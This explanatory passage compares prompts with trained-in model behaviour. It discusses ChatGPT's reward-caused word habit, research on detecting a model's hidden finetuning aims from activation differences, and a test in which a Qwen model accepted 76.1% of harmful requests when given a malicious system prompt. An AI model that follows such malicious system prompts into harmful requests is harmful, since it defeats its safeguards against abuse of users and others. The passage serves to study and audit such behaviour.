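A developer can easily read and edit a prompt, but has to notice a trained-in behavior, find its cause and retrain the model to change it.

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins shows how slow this can be. Users complained about odd habits of speech after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, when use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. OpenAI found the cause only after releasing GPT-5.4, by comparing training outputs that contained words for creatures with outputs that didn't. It then removed the reward responsible and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the habit too. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction against it to the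 prompt of its coding tool, and published a command that lets users delete the instruction.

Comparing a model with its earlier version can help reveal what it was trained to do. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a single subject shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text. An AI agent with access to these shifts was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only question the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. But the method requires the earlier model, and mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. Commercial training usually mixes many kinds of data, so a single absorbed instruction may be much harder to find.

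A developer who has kept the earlier weights can undo an absorbed behavior by restoring them, but this also discards everything the model has learned since. A behavior trained into a separate adapter is easier to undo, because the developer can just remove the adapter.

Fixation also has benefits. A trained-in behavior still works when an application developer forgets the prompt or a long conversation weakens its influence. Users can't delete it or copy its wording, and every application built on the model gets the same behavior. Fixation matters most for rules that should hold against the user's wishes. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the original Qwen model's refusal of harmful requests was still too plastic. The model accepted none of these requests by default, but it accepted 76.1% of them when given a malicious system prompt.

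The same resistance is a fault when users should be able to change a preference. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with meat by default but should stop when it learns that the user is vegan. A developer who trains in such a default should also test whether the model can still follow the opposite instruction, because testing only the default would not show if the model had lost this ability.
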